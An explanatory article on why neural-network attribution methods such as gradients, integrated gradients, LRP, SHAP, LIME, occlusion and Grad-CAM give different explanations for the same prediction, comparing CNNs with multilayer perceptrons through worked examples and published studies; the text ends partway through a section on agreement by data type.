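# Why explanations of the same prediction disagree: attribution methods, CNNs and multilayer perceptrons

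## What is an explanation of a neural network's prediction?

An explanation of a neural network's prediction is usually a list of scores, one for each part of the input, that represent how much each part mattered to the output. Researchers call this list an attribution and the procedures that compute it attribution methods. For an image, the parts are pixels, and software draws the scores as a heatmap, a coloured overlay that is strongest where the scores are highest. Engineers use attributions to debug networks, and institutions report them when they have to justify an automated decision. But two attributions for the same prediction often differ, sometimes a great deal.

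In *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to recognise handwritten digits. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN), in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and the units share their weights across positions. It classified 99.0% of the test digits correctly. Another was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit of a layer connects to every unit of the next, with batch normalization, an extra step that rescales the signals between layers. It classified 97.4% correctly. They applied the same attribution method to both networks. The CNN's heatmaps highlighted the digit, while the MLP's covered the whole middle of the image, including the empty background around the strokes.

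The two networks nearly always give a digit the same label, apparently on different evidence. But the MLP may rely on the strokes too, and the attribution method may have made an error when working backwards through the rescaling step. Heatmaps alone can't show which reading is right, but Guillemot and colleagues lean towards the second, partly because an MLP without batch normalization (97.8% correct) produced heatmaps that did pick out the digit, though with less contrast than the CNN's.

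### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A neural network passes this list through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network's outputs match the labels.

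MLPs and CNNs differ in what each unit receives as input. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained one of each to identify the decade of a world map showing one year's temperatures. Each map has 144 by 95 grid points, or 13,680 numbers. The MLP takes these as one long row, and every unit in its first layer has a separate weight for each number. Its structure doesn't encode which grid points are neighbours. The CNN keeps the numbers in their grid, and each unit in its first layer receives a window of 6 by 6 points. The same 36 weights, called a filter, slide across the map in steps of two, so a filter that learns a pattern over Australia also responds to it over Brazil.

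Both kinds of network produce one raw score, or logit, per class, here one per decade. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. If the second logit falls from 1 to 0, the probability of the first class rises from 67% to 79%, although its own logit has not changed. An attribution for that probability would therefore give credit to whatever lowered the second logit, while an attribution for the first logit would not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit as the quantity to explain.

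The gradient for an input number is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the logit for "seven" by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. It takes little computation to get the gradients for all pixels at once. However, they only describe how the network responds to very small changes to the image, and it may respond quite differently to slightly larger ones.

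### Attribution, and what it compares against

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, each giving that feature's contribution to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents absence. It is needed because when people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A network has no built-in way to represent a missing pixel, so whoever wants the explanation has to choose a baseline. For images the usual choice is an all-black picture. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average input, a sample from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

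The choice of baseline is easy to overlook, but it changes what a heatmap explains. Bommer and colleagues standardised their data by subtracting from each grid point its mean over the training maps, then used a baseline of all zeros for two of their methods. Because an all-zero map in the standardised data is the average map, the heatmaps from those methods show how departures from average temperatures contributed to the prediction.

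Attributions of this kind are post-hoc explanations, computed for an already trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) contrasts them with approaches that make a network easier to interpret by changing it or its training. Most attributions are also local, meaning that they concern one prediction rather than the network's general behaviour.

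There are four main families of methods.

- Gradient methods start from the slopes described above. Some average them over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad) or along a path from the baseline to the input (Integrated Gradients).
- Relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it rests on the input features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method in the digit example, works like this, and so does DeepLIFT.
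- Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the input and record how the output responds. Occlusion covers a patch at a time; SHAP averages over many combinations of present and absent features.
- A local surrogate method, of which LIME is the standard example, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of one input and reports the simple model's weights.

Attribution methods can measure different quantities. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) uses a picture of a scooter as an example. A sensitivity analysis, such as a plain gradient, finds the pixels that, if changed, would make the picture more or less like a scooter. A decomposition, such as LRP, divides the score the picture received among its pixels. The same pixel can therefore matter a lot in a sensitivity analysis and very little in a decomposition,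 or the reverse.

### Three meanings of "the same prediction"

Two networks can make the same prediction for different reasons. This sounds odd largely because "same" is ambiguous. In the weakest sense, it means only that both networks give one input the same label. Two networks trained to tell cats from dogs have only two labels to choose from, so they will agree on many pictures even if they reach their answers differently.

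A stronger sense requires the same scores on all the available data. Published definitions are often slightly weaker. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) defines "prediction equivalence" as giving the same label to every example in a dataset, even if the scores differ. Two networks can agree on a whole dataset and still have learned different things. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained an MLP and a CNN on 4,000 images, each with a star or a moon on it. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. Both networks labelled 100% of the training images correctly. When the researchers then placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas, the CNN stayed at 100%, but the MLP fell to 51.0%, close to chance, because it had learned where the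 shapes were and not what they looked like.

Two networks can produce identical scores even though the correct attributions for them differ. Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always show the same reading. One network uses only the left thermometer, the other uses only the right, and they otherwise do the same arithmetic. Their scores are identical on every recorded day, but a correct attribution gives all the credit to the left thermometer for the first network and to the right thermometer for the second.

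In the strongest sense, two networks make the same prediction only if they give the same output on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues call such networks functionally equivalent. Networks with different architectures can be equivalent, because any convolutional layer can be rewritten as a fully connected one. Guillemot and colleagues show how with a 5-by-5 image and a 2-by-2 filter. The filter has four weights and fits into 16 positions. The equivalent fully connected layer has 16 times 25, or 400, weights, of which 336 are zero and the other 64 repeat the filter's four values. There is no particular reason to expect two separately trained networks to be equivalent, and comparing their outputs on a test set cannot establish that they are, because the test set contains only some of the possible inputs.

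The argument that two networks' explanations should match is strong only if the networks give the same output for every input. If attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, it is hard to see what could justify dividing it differently for two such networks. Sundararajan and colleagues require attribution methods to give the same attributions for both networks, and call this requirement implementation invariance.

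### Where disagreement comes from

Four things can make two attributions differ, and they call for different responses.

The most obvious source of disagreement is the method. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a well-known CNN called VGG-16 classified as a greyhound. Two gradient methods highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer, highlighted only the area of the book. The network and the prediction were the same, so the difference must come from the methods. This kind of disagreement, called method disagreement, also arises within a single method when its settings change, especially the baseline, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out.

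The remaining sources can produce model disagreement, where one method gives different scores for two networks that make the same prediction. Often the networks have learned different functions, as the star-and-moon networks did, and an attribution that showed the difference would be working as intended. Which function a network learns depends partly on its inductive bias, the preference of an architecture and its training for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Model disagreement also occurs with other kinds of model. Thackshanaramana describes a defendant whom two statistical models both rate as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in a model made of decision trees and age in a logistic regression.

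Attribution scores can also depend on how a network is built, even when the function it computes is the same. LRP and DeepLIFT work through the layers one at a time, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that they can give different attributions to networks that produce the same output for every input. Plain gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad always give such networks the same attributions, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

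Explanations can also differ by chance. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so running the same training procedure twice produces two different networks. Several attribution methods also draw random samples, so their results can change from one run to the next.

In practice, these sources of disagreement occur together. Bommer and colleagues compared heatmaps for their temperature networks and found that the CNN's relevance clustered in groups of neighbouring pixels, while the MLP's could change from one pixel to the next. The networks had similar accuracy (71% and 67%), so a difference in skill is unlikely to be the cause. It is still unclear how much of the contrast comes from the networks computing different functions and how much comes from the way the scores are passed back through different layers.

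### Faithful or merely convincing

Only some disagreements mean that at least one explanation is wrong. Identifying them requires knowing what makes an explanation right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

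An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. This would help users, who would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will act on it.

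They therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need one. Guillemot and colleagues expected a good heatmap of a digit to show the pixels that a human eye would pick. The CNN's heatmaps were better by that standard, but it is a standard of plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the MLP used the whole middle of the image, then a heatmap covering the whole middle was the faithful one.

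Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two agreeing models differently. The thermometers show that this is wrong when "the same predictions" means predictions on the available data, because a faithful method has to explain the two thermometers differently. The assumption is much more reasonable for functionally equivalent networks, but even these may go through different intermediate steps, and one may reasonably want an explanation to reflect those steps.

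Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so every method fails on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

### Putting a number on disagreement

Comparing the raw scores of two methods makes little sense because the methods use different units. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanations, and 24 held this view. The data scientists mostly compared the order of the features. Here are two invented explanations for a loan refusal, each ranking the same five features from most to least important.

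| Feature | Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Debt | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Years in job | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the share of the *k* most important features that the two lists have in common. The analyst chooses *k*, and the result depends heavily on that choice. For *k* = 3 the overlap is 3/3, or 1, because both lists put income, debt and missed payments in the top three. For *k* = 2 it is 1/2, because only debt is in both top twos. For *k* = 1 it is zero.

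Rank correlation compares the whole order of the features. The usual measure, Spearman's, is 1 for identical orders, -1 for exactly reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. For *n* features without ties it equals 1 - 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² - 1)), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. In the table *D* is 10 and *n* is 5, so the correlation is 1 - 60/120, or 0.5. Thackshanaramana counts a disagreement as substantial when the correlation is below 0.5, so this one would narrowly fail to qualify. The applicant might still consider it substantial, because the main problem was income in one explanation and missed payments in the other.

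Both measures can also miss contradictions between explanations. Krishna and colleagues ignore the sign of the scores when they compute top-k overlap, ranking features only by the size of their scores. Two explanations can therefore have the same top features even if a feature's score favours the decision in one and opposes it in the other. One data scientist they interviewed had seen explanations of a loan denial disagree in this way about a past bankruptcy. Krishna and colleagues add a separate measure, sign agreement, which counts a shared top feature only if its score has the same sign in both explanations.

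## Why do two methods disagree about one network?

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because one may measure how sensitive the output is to each input while the other divides the output among the inputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model. The model predicts that two investments, x₁ and x₂, will together be worth 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. An investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the predicted total is $115,000. The second investment matters more if she is deciding where to put her next dollar, because the slopes are 1.05 and 10. If she wants to know where the $115,000 comes from, the first matters more, because it contributes $105,000 and the second contributes $10,000.

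Ancona and colleagues prove that five methods return these amounts on a linear model like this one with a baseline of zero: gradient times input, integrated gradients, a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and occlusion. Neural networks are rarely linear, and on a non-linear network these methods can divide even the same total differently. In the worked examples below, the differences come from saturation, where the output stops responding to a feature, and from interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

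### Slopes and saturation

In the formulas that follow, f is the score to be explained, xᵢ is one input feature and x′ is the baseline.

The **gradient** of a feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how the score responds to a very small change in it.

**Gradient times input** is xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. It measures what the feature would have contributed if the slope had been constant from zero to xᵢ.

**Integrated gradients** drops the assumption of a constant slope. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

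(xᵢ - x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over the points x′ + α(x - x′), as α goes from 0 to 1

Integrated gradients measures how much of the change in score between baseline and input comes from each feature when all the features change together at a steady pace. The attributions always add up to the total change in score, f(x) - f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the method, report that 20 to 300 evaluations of the network are enough to compute the attributions.

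A very small network shows how these can differ. Write ReLU(z) for the function that returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise, and let

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) - ReLU(x₁ - 1) + 0.5x₂

The output rises as x₁ rises from 0 to 1. Above 1, the second term cancels any further increase in the first, so the output stays flat. At the input (2, 1), the output is 2 - 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Since x₁ is on the flat part, its slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0.5). For integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2α, α). The slope for x₁ is 1 for the first half of the path, until 2α reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1. The slope for x₂ is 0.5 throughout and x₂ changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5. The integrated gradients attributions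 are therefore (1, 0.5), which add up to the output of 1.5 and make x₁ the most important feature instead of x₂.

This is called saturation, and it is common in classifiers because a softmax probability that is already close to 100% can hardly rise further, whatever the evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the zero as a defect because it violates their requirement that a feature receive a non-zero attribution if the input and its baseline differ only in that feature and get different outputs. But the zero is correct if the question is whether a slightly lower x₁ would have changed the result, because it would not have.

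SmoothGrad helps only if some of its noisy copies of the input fall outside the flat part. *Saliency Maps* reports a suggested noise level of 10-20% of the range of the input values and about 50 copies. If the inputs ranged from 0 to 2, noise at that level would seldom take x₁ from 2 to below 1, so x₁'s score would stay near zero.

### Removing features, and interaction

**Occlusion** replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the score falls:

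f(x) - f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

It measures what the network would lose if that feature alone were missing. On g it gives (1, 0.5), the same as integrated gradients, because x₁ and x₂ contribute through separate terms. The agreement breaks down when features interact, as they do in this network:

h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ - x₂)

At (2, 1) the output is 1. With zero as the baseline, there are four combinations of present and absent features.

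| Features present | Input | Output of h |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Only x₁ | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Only x₂ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

Removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its occlusion score is 1. Removing x₂ raises the output from 1 to 2, so its score is -1. The two scores add up to zero, although the output is 1.

**Shapley values**, which SHAP estimates, come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Start with no features and add them one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it arrives. As a formula, with n features and v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present, it is

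the sum, over all sets S without feature i, of s!(n - s - 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) - v(S)]

where s is the number of features in S. For h there are two orders. If x₁ arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and x₂ then lowers it by 1. If x₂ arrives first, it changes nothing, and x₁ then raises the output by 1. The averages are 1.5 for x₁ and -0.5 for x₂, which add up to 1.

Integrated gradients gives a third answer. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), x₁ is larger than x₂ everywhere after the starting point, so the ReLU stays active. The slopes are therefore constant at 1 and -1, and the attributions are (2, -1). The path does not go near (0, 1), where the ReLU outputs zero.

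So, ignoring signs, x₁ is twice as important as x₂ according to integrated gradients, three times as important according to Shapley values, and equally important according to occlusion. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) splits a network's output into the effect each feature has alone and the extra effect that features have in combination. In h, x₁ alone has an effect of 2 and x₂ alone has none. Together they produce 1, so the interaction is 1 - 2 - 0, or -1. Occlusion adds the full -1 to both features' scores, Shapley values add half to each, and integrated gradients adds all of it to x₂'s score. The paper proves that fourteen methods can be written as weighted sums of such effects, and it identifies the weights as the essential difference between the methods.

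Deng and colleagues give the example of a network that scores a picture as a study room: 3 points for a book, and 2 more if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. When all three are present, the score is 5, and Shapley values give the book 3⅔ and the desk and lamp ⅔ each. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the others 2 each, which adds up to 9. Gradient times input also gives 5, 2 and 2, because it takes the slope at the actual input, where the desk and lamp are present. Deng and colleagues describe gradient times input as crediting only independent effects, since it treats the network as linear, but this is easy to misread because the credits here include the joint effect of the three objects.

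Deng and colleagues propose three principles for dividing credit among features: a feature gets all of its own effect, an interaction is credited only to the features that take part in it, and the whole interaction is credited. These rule out occlusion, but Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy them, so the principles don't identify a single right division.

Two uniqueness theorems also support different methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's attribution doesn't fall if its contribution rises or stays the same in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats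 interchangeable features alike. The theorems compare different sets of candidates, and the methods they identify can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) and Shapley values give (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

Interactions between pixels visibly affect real heatmaps. Ancona and colleagues compared two explanations of a CNN's decision that a handwritten digit was a zero. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty space in the middle of the digit, but single-pixel occlusion did not. They then set pixels to zero in the order each method ranked them. Following the occlusion ranking changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking changed it more. They think this happened because each background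 pixel matters little while its neighbours are intact, but many of them matter together. The size of the occluding patch matters for the same reason. On a photograph, their occlusion maps focused on the main subject only when the patches were large.

### LIME, and the meaning of "absent"

**LIME** also removes features, but many at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random sets of patches, and run the network on each altered copy. They then fit a linear model to the results, choosing weights w that minimise

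the sum, over the altered copies z, of exp(-D²/σ²) × [f(z) - w·z′]²

Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are present, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with that distance. A further condition limits the number of non-zero weights so that people can read the result. Each weight measures how much its patch adds to the score, on average, across altered copies of this image.

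For h, LIME's result depends on σ, a setting the user may never look at. Suppose the fit uses all four combinations and a constant term, and D² is the number of absent features. If σ is very large, all the combinations count equally and LIME gives the Shapley values, (1.5, -0.5). If σ is very small, the combination with no features present hardly counts, and the result approaches the occlusion scores, (1, -1). With σ = 1, the result is about (1.27, -0.73).

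The match with Shapley values at large σ is exact only because there are two inputs. Lundberg and Lee show that, in general, a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values only with a particular set of weights, which they use in Kernel SHAP. With four features, these weights are 0.25 for each combination with one or three features present and 0.125 for each combination with two, and the fit must be exact when all features or none are present. LIME's usual weights instead decline as more features go missing.

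This kind of explanation cannot describe some model behaviour, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of present and absent patches cannot express it.

The choice of baseline can also change the result, and each result is correct for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0), but (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0), because only x₂ differs between that baseline and the input.

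SHAP involves a less obvious version of this choice. Lundberg and Lee define the score with some features missing as the network's expected output given the known features. Because this is hard to compute, in practice they approximate it by assuming that the features are independent and filling in the missing ones regardless of the known ones. The two approaches can give different scores when features are correlated. The network from the previous section, for example, reads only the left of two thermometers that always agree. Filling in missing readings independently gives the left thermometer all the credit. Inferring them from the known readings gives each thermometer half, because the left reading can be inferred from the right one. The first approach credits the inputs the network uses in its calculation, while the second credits inputs for the information they provide about its output.

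### Passing the score back through the layers

In **layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP), the relevance of the output unit is the score itself, and each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j, which is the activation of i times the connecting weight, and bⱼ for the constant, or bias, that unit j adds. Under the **z-rule**, the relevance of unit i is

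Rᵢ = the sum over j of Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ/(bⱼ + the sum of all contributions to j)

In practice, a small number in the denominator prevents division by zero. The result measures how much of the score each feature accounts for when each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, both positive and negative.

In g, the output of 1.5 is the sum of 2 from the first ReLU, -1 from the second and 0.5 from x₂. LRP assigns all of the first ReLU's relevance to x₁. The second ReLU's input is 1, made up of 2 from x₁ and -1 from its bias, so x₁ gets 2/1 of that ReLU's relevance of -1, which is -2. The 2 and -2 cancel, so LRP gives (0, 0.5), and the missing 1 goes to the bias. Gradient times input gives the same result, and Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree in networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU. Under this rule, LRP has the same problem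 with saturation as the gradient.

The **alpha-beta rule** handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = the sum over j of Rⱼ × (α × i's share of the positive contributions to j - β × i's share of the negative ones)

with α - β = 1. Bommer and colleagues give α = 1 and β = 0 as the default, so that only positive contributions count. It then measures each feature's share of the evidence in favour. In g, the positive contributions to the output are 2 and 0.5, so the score of 1.5 is split into 1.2 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂. The most important feature under the z-rule was x₂, and now it is x₁. In h the rule gives (1, 0), and the evidence against disappears.

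A **composite rule** uses different rules for different types of layer, for example the alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers and the z-rule in fully connected ones. It has no single formula, and what it measures depends on which rules it combines. An MLP has only fully connected layers, so the same composite rule can involve different calculations in an MLP than in a CNN.

DeepLIFT passes back differences from a baseline instead of the score. It replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In g, the second ReLU's input goes from -1 at the baseline to 1, and its output goes from 0 to 1, so its slope is 0.5. The first ReLU has a slope of 1. The attribution for x₁ is therefore 2 × (1 - 0.5) = 1, the same as with integrated gradients here.

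Whether LRP satisfies implementation invariance can depend on the rule. Suppose one network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and another computes the same function as 2ReLU(x₁) - ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with three separate units. At (1, 1), the alpha-beta rule with its default values gives (1, 1) for the first network and (1⅓, ⅔) for the second. The z-rule gives (1, 1) for both, because in a ReLU network it equals gradient times input, and gradients depend only on the function.

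These are the results for both examples. The sums are worth comparing with the outputs, which are 1.5 for g and 1 for h.

| Method | g at (2, 1) | h at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0.5) | (1, -1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0.5) | (2, -1) |
| LRP, z-rule | (0, 0.5) | (2, -1) |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule (1 and 0) | (1.2, 0.3) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0.5) | (2, -1) |
| Shapley values | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, -0.5) |
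| Occlusion | (1, 0.5) | (1, -1) |
| LIME | (1, 0.5) | between (1, -1) and (1.5, -0.5) |

A better formula cannot remove the problem entirely. Ancona and colleagues ask whether the attributions of any group of features can always add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. They prove that, for the methods they study, this happens only if the network behaves linearly. One number per feature is too few to describe the effect of every combination of features. A very shallow MLP that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly in their tests, and the methods agreed.

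### Eight methods as one

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods all approximate the network near one input with a linear model, as LIME does explicitly. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of altered inputs on which the linear model has to match the network well, and in their loss, which is how they measure the linear model's errors.

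| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to the input | Slope |
| Gradient | The same, with the noise shrinking to nothing | Slope |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Random noise added to the input | Output |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slope |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the factor close to 1 | Slope |
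| LIME | Sets of features removed, small sets counting most | Output |
| Kernel SHAP | Sets of features removed, with Shapley weights | Output |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Change in output |

LRP and Grad-CAM do not fit the view that explanations approximate the function a network computes. Such an explanation cannot change when the network's internal structure changes but its function stays the same, whereas an LRP explanation can.

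This account leads to what Han and colleagues call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same input where its worst error is at least d. By the definition of d, the explanation's error is at least d at the input where it does worst, and a line from the original input to that point is a neighbourhood that contains this error. For g at (2, 1), the gradient corresponds to the linear model 1 + 0.5x₂, which is exactly right wherever x₁ is at least 1 and wrong by 1 when x₁ is 0.

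The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the second neighbourhood can extend any distance from the original input and may contain inputs that nobody cares about. It therefore leaves open whether some methods are better than others for a given purpose. It does show that "the best explanation" has no meaning until someone specifies the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues point out that this choice then determines the best linear approximation.

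They also ran an experiment on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each method had ranked as least important and recorded how much the output changed. A good explanation should lead to small changes. The methods that did best were those whose neighbourhoods resembled the way the features were altered. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

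Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the model being explained when that model is linear. For continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test, while the others return each weight multiplied by the input value. The test is reasonable for a method that is supposed to approximate a function, but it resolves the disagreement by fixing in advance which question the explanation should answer. The investor would get the weights, 1.05 and 10, even if she wanted to know where her $115,000 came from.

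Their better argument against removal methods is that a function can change a lot between "present" and "absent" and still return to its starting value. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both x = 1 and x = 0, so occlusion gives the feature a score of zero at x = 1, even though the output is sensitive to it there, with a slope of about -3.14. In g, by contrast, the gradient missed a feature that had raised the output.

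*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. If the function could be anything at all, a user learns nothing about it from common explanation methods beyond what the prediction already revealed. For instance, a user can't infer anything about the output of g at (1.9, 1) from its gradient at (2, 1) without assuming that g doesn't bend sharply in between. Explanations become informative once the user can assume that the function is simple or changes slowly. For a large network, that assumption needs evidence beyond the heatmap.

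### Grad-CAM and the parts of an image that a network cannot use

**Grad-CAM** stops partway back through the network, usually at the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a set of feature maps, each a small grid that records where in the image one learned pattern appears. Write Aᵏ for the k-th map and y for the score of the class. The method takes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of a map, averages these gradients into one weight αₖ, and computes

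ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + ...)

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Grad-CAM measures where patterns that generally favour the class are present.

Grad-CAM enlarges a heatmap from one of the network's layers to the size of the image, so it needs a layer whose units still have positions. In a CNN, a cell in the top left of a feature map depends on the top left of the image. A hidden unit in an MLP draws on every pixel, so it has no location and the layer can't produce a heatmap. Comparing a CNN with an MLP therefore requires another method.

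Grad-CAM's single weight per map also causes errors. For example, a feature map might have an upper and a lower cell, each with an activation of 3, while the next layer uses only the upper cell, with a weight of 1. The gradients are 1 and 0, which Grad-CAM averages to 0.5, so it gives both cells a score of 1.5. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives scores of 3 and 0.

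In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, a 2025 conference paper, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested whether this happens in a realistic network. They modified VGG-16, the CNN from the greyhound example, by permanently setting to zero the weights that connect the lower part of its last feature maps to the next layer, so the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. After training, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% without the modification. They then made images containing two objects of the same class, one in the part the network could use and one in the part it could not.

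Grad-CAM highlighted both. The magnitude of its scores in the unusable strip averaged 22.7% of the whole heatmap's on one set of images and 21.6% on the other. Six related methods also highlighted the strip. EigenCAM's figures exceeded 50%, and those of the other five were between 18.5% and 32.7%. HiResCAM's figure was zero on both sets. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that we should expect this behavior from Grad-CAM in a simple CNN with enough filters, but the proof covers only untrained networks.

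Unlike the disagreements over g and h, this one has a wrong answer. Pixels that cannot affect the output did not contribute to it, whatever baseline or neighbourhood is chosen. The heatmap still shows accurately where certain patterns appear, but people usually read it as showing what the network used. The same fault might explain why Grad-CAM highlighted the book instead of the greyhound, but that network had no blocked region, so it may have actually used the area around the book.

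## How often do methods disagree, and how do people choose between them?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from the explainable machine learning groups of three American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. People who use only one method may be less familiar with such conflicts.

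The interviewees usually look at the five to ten features with the highest scores. They consider two explanations to disagree if the top features differ (21 of 25), if the signs of their scores differ (19), or if their order differs (18). Sixteen also check the order of particular features, such as whether salary matters more than credit score. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Three of them are top-k overlap, sign agreement and rank correlation, and the others are:

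- Rank agreement, the share of the top *k* features that have the same position in both lists.
- Signed rank agreement, which also requires the same sign.
- Pairwise rank agreement, the share of all pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

### Agreement by type of data

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) to four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables. COMPAS has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has twenty about each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, two models made of decision trees, and an MLP with three hidden layers. The other datasets were news sentences, which an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word) sorted by topic, and photographs, which a CNN called ResNet-18 classified.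 Only LIME and Kernel SHAP could explain the tree models, because those models have no gradients.

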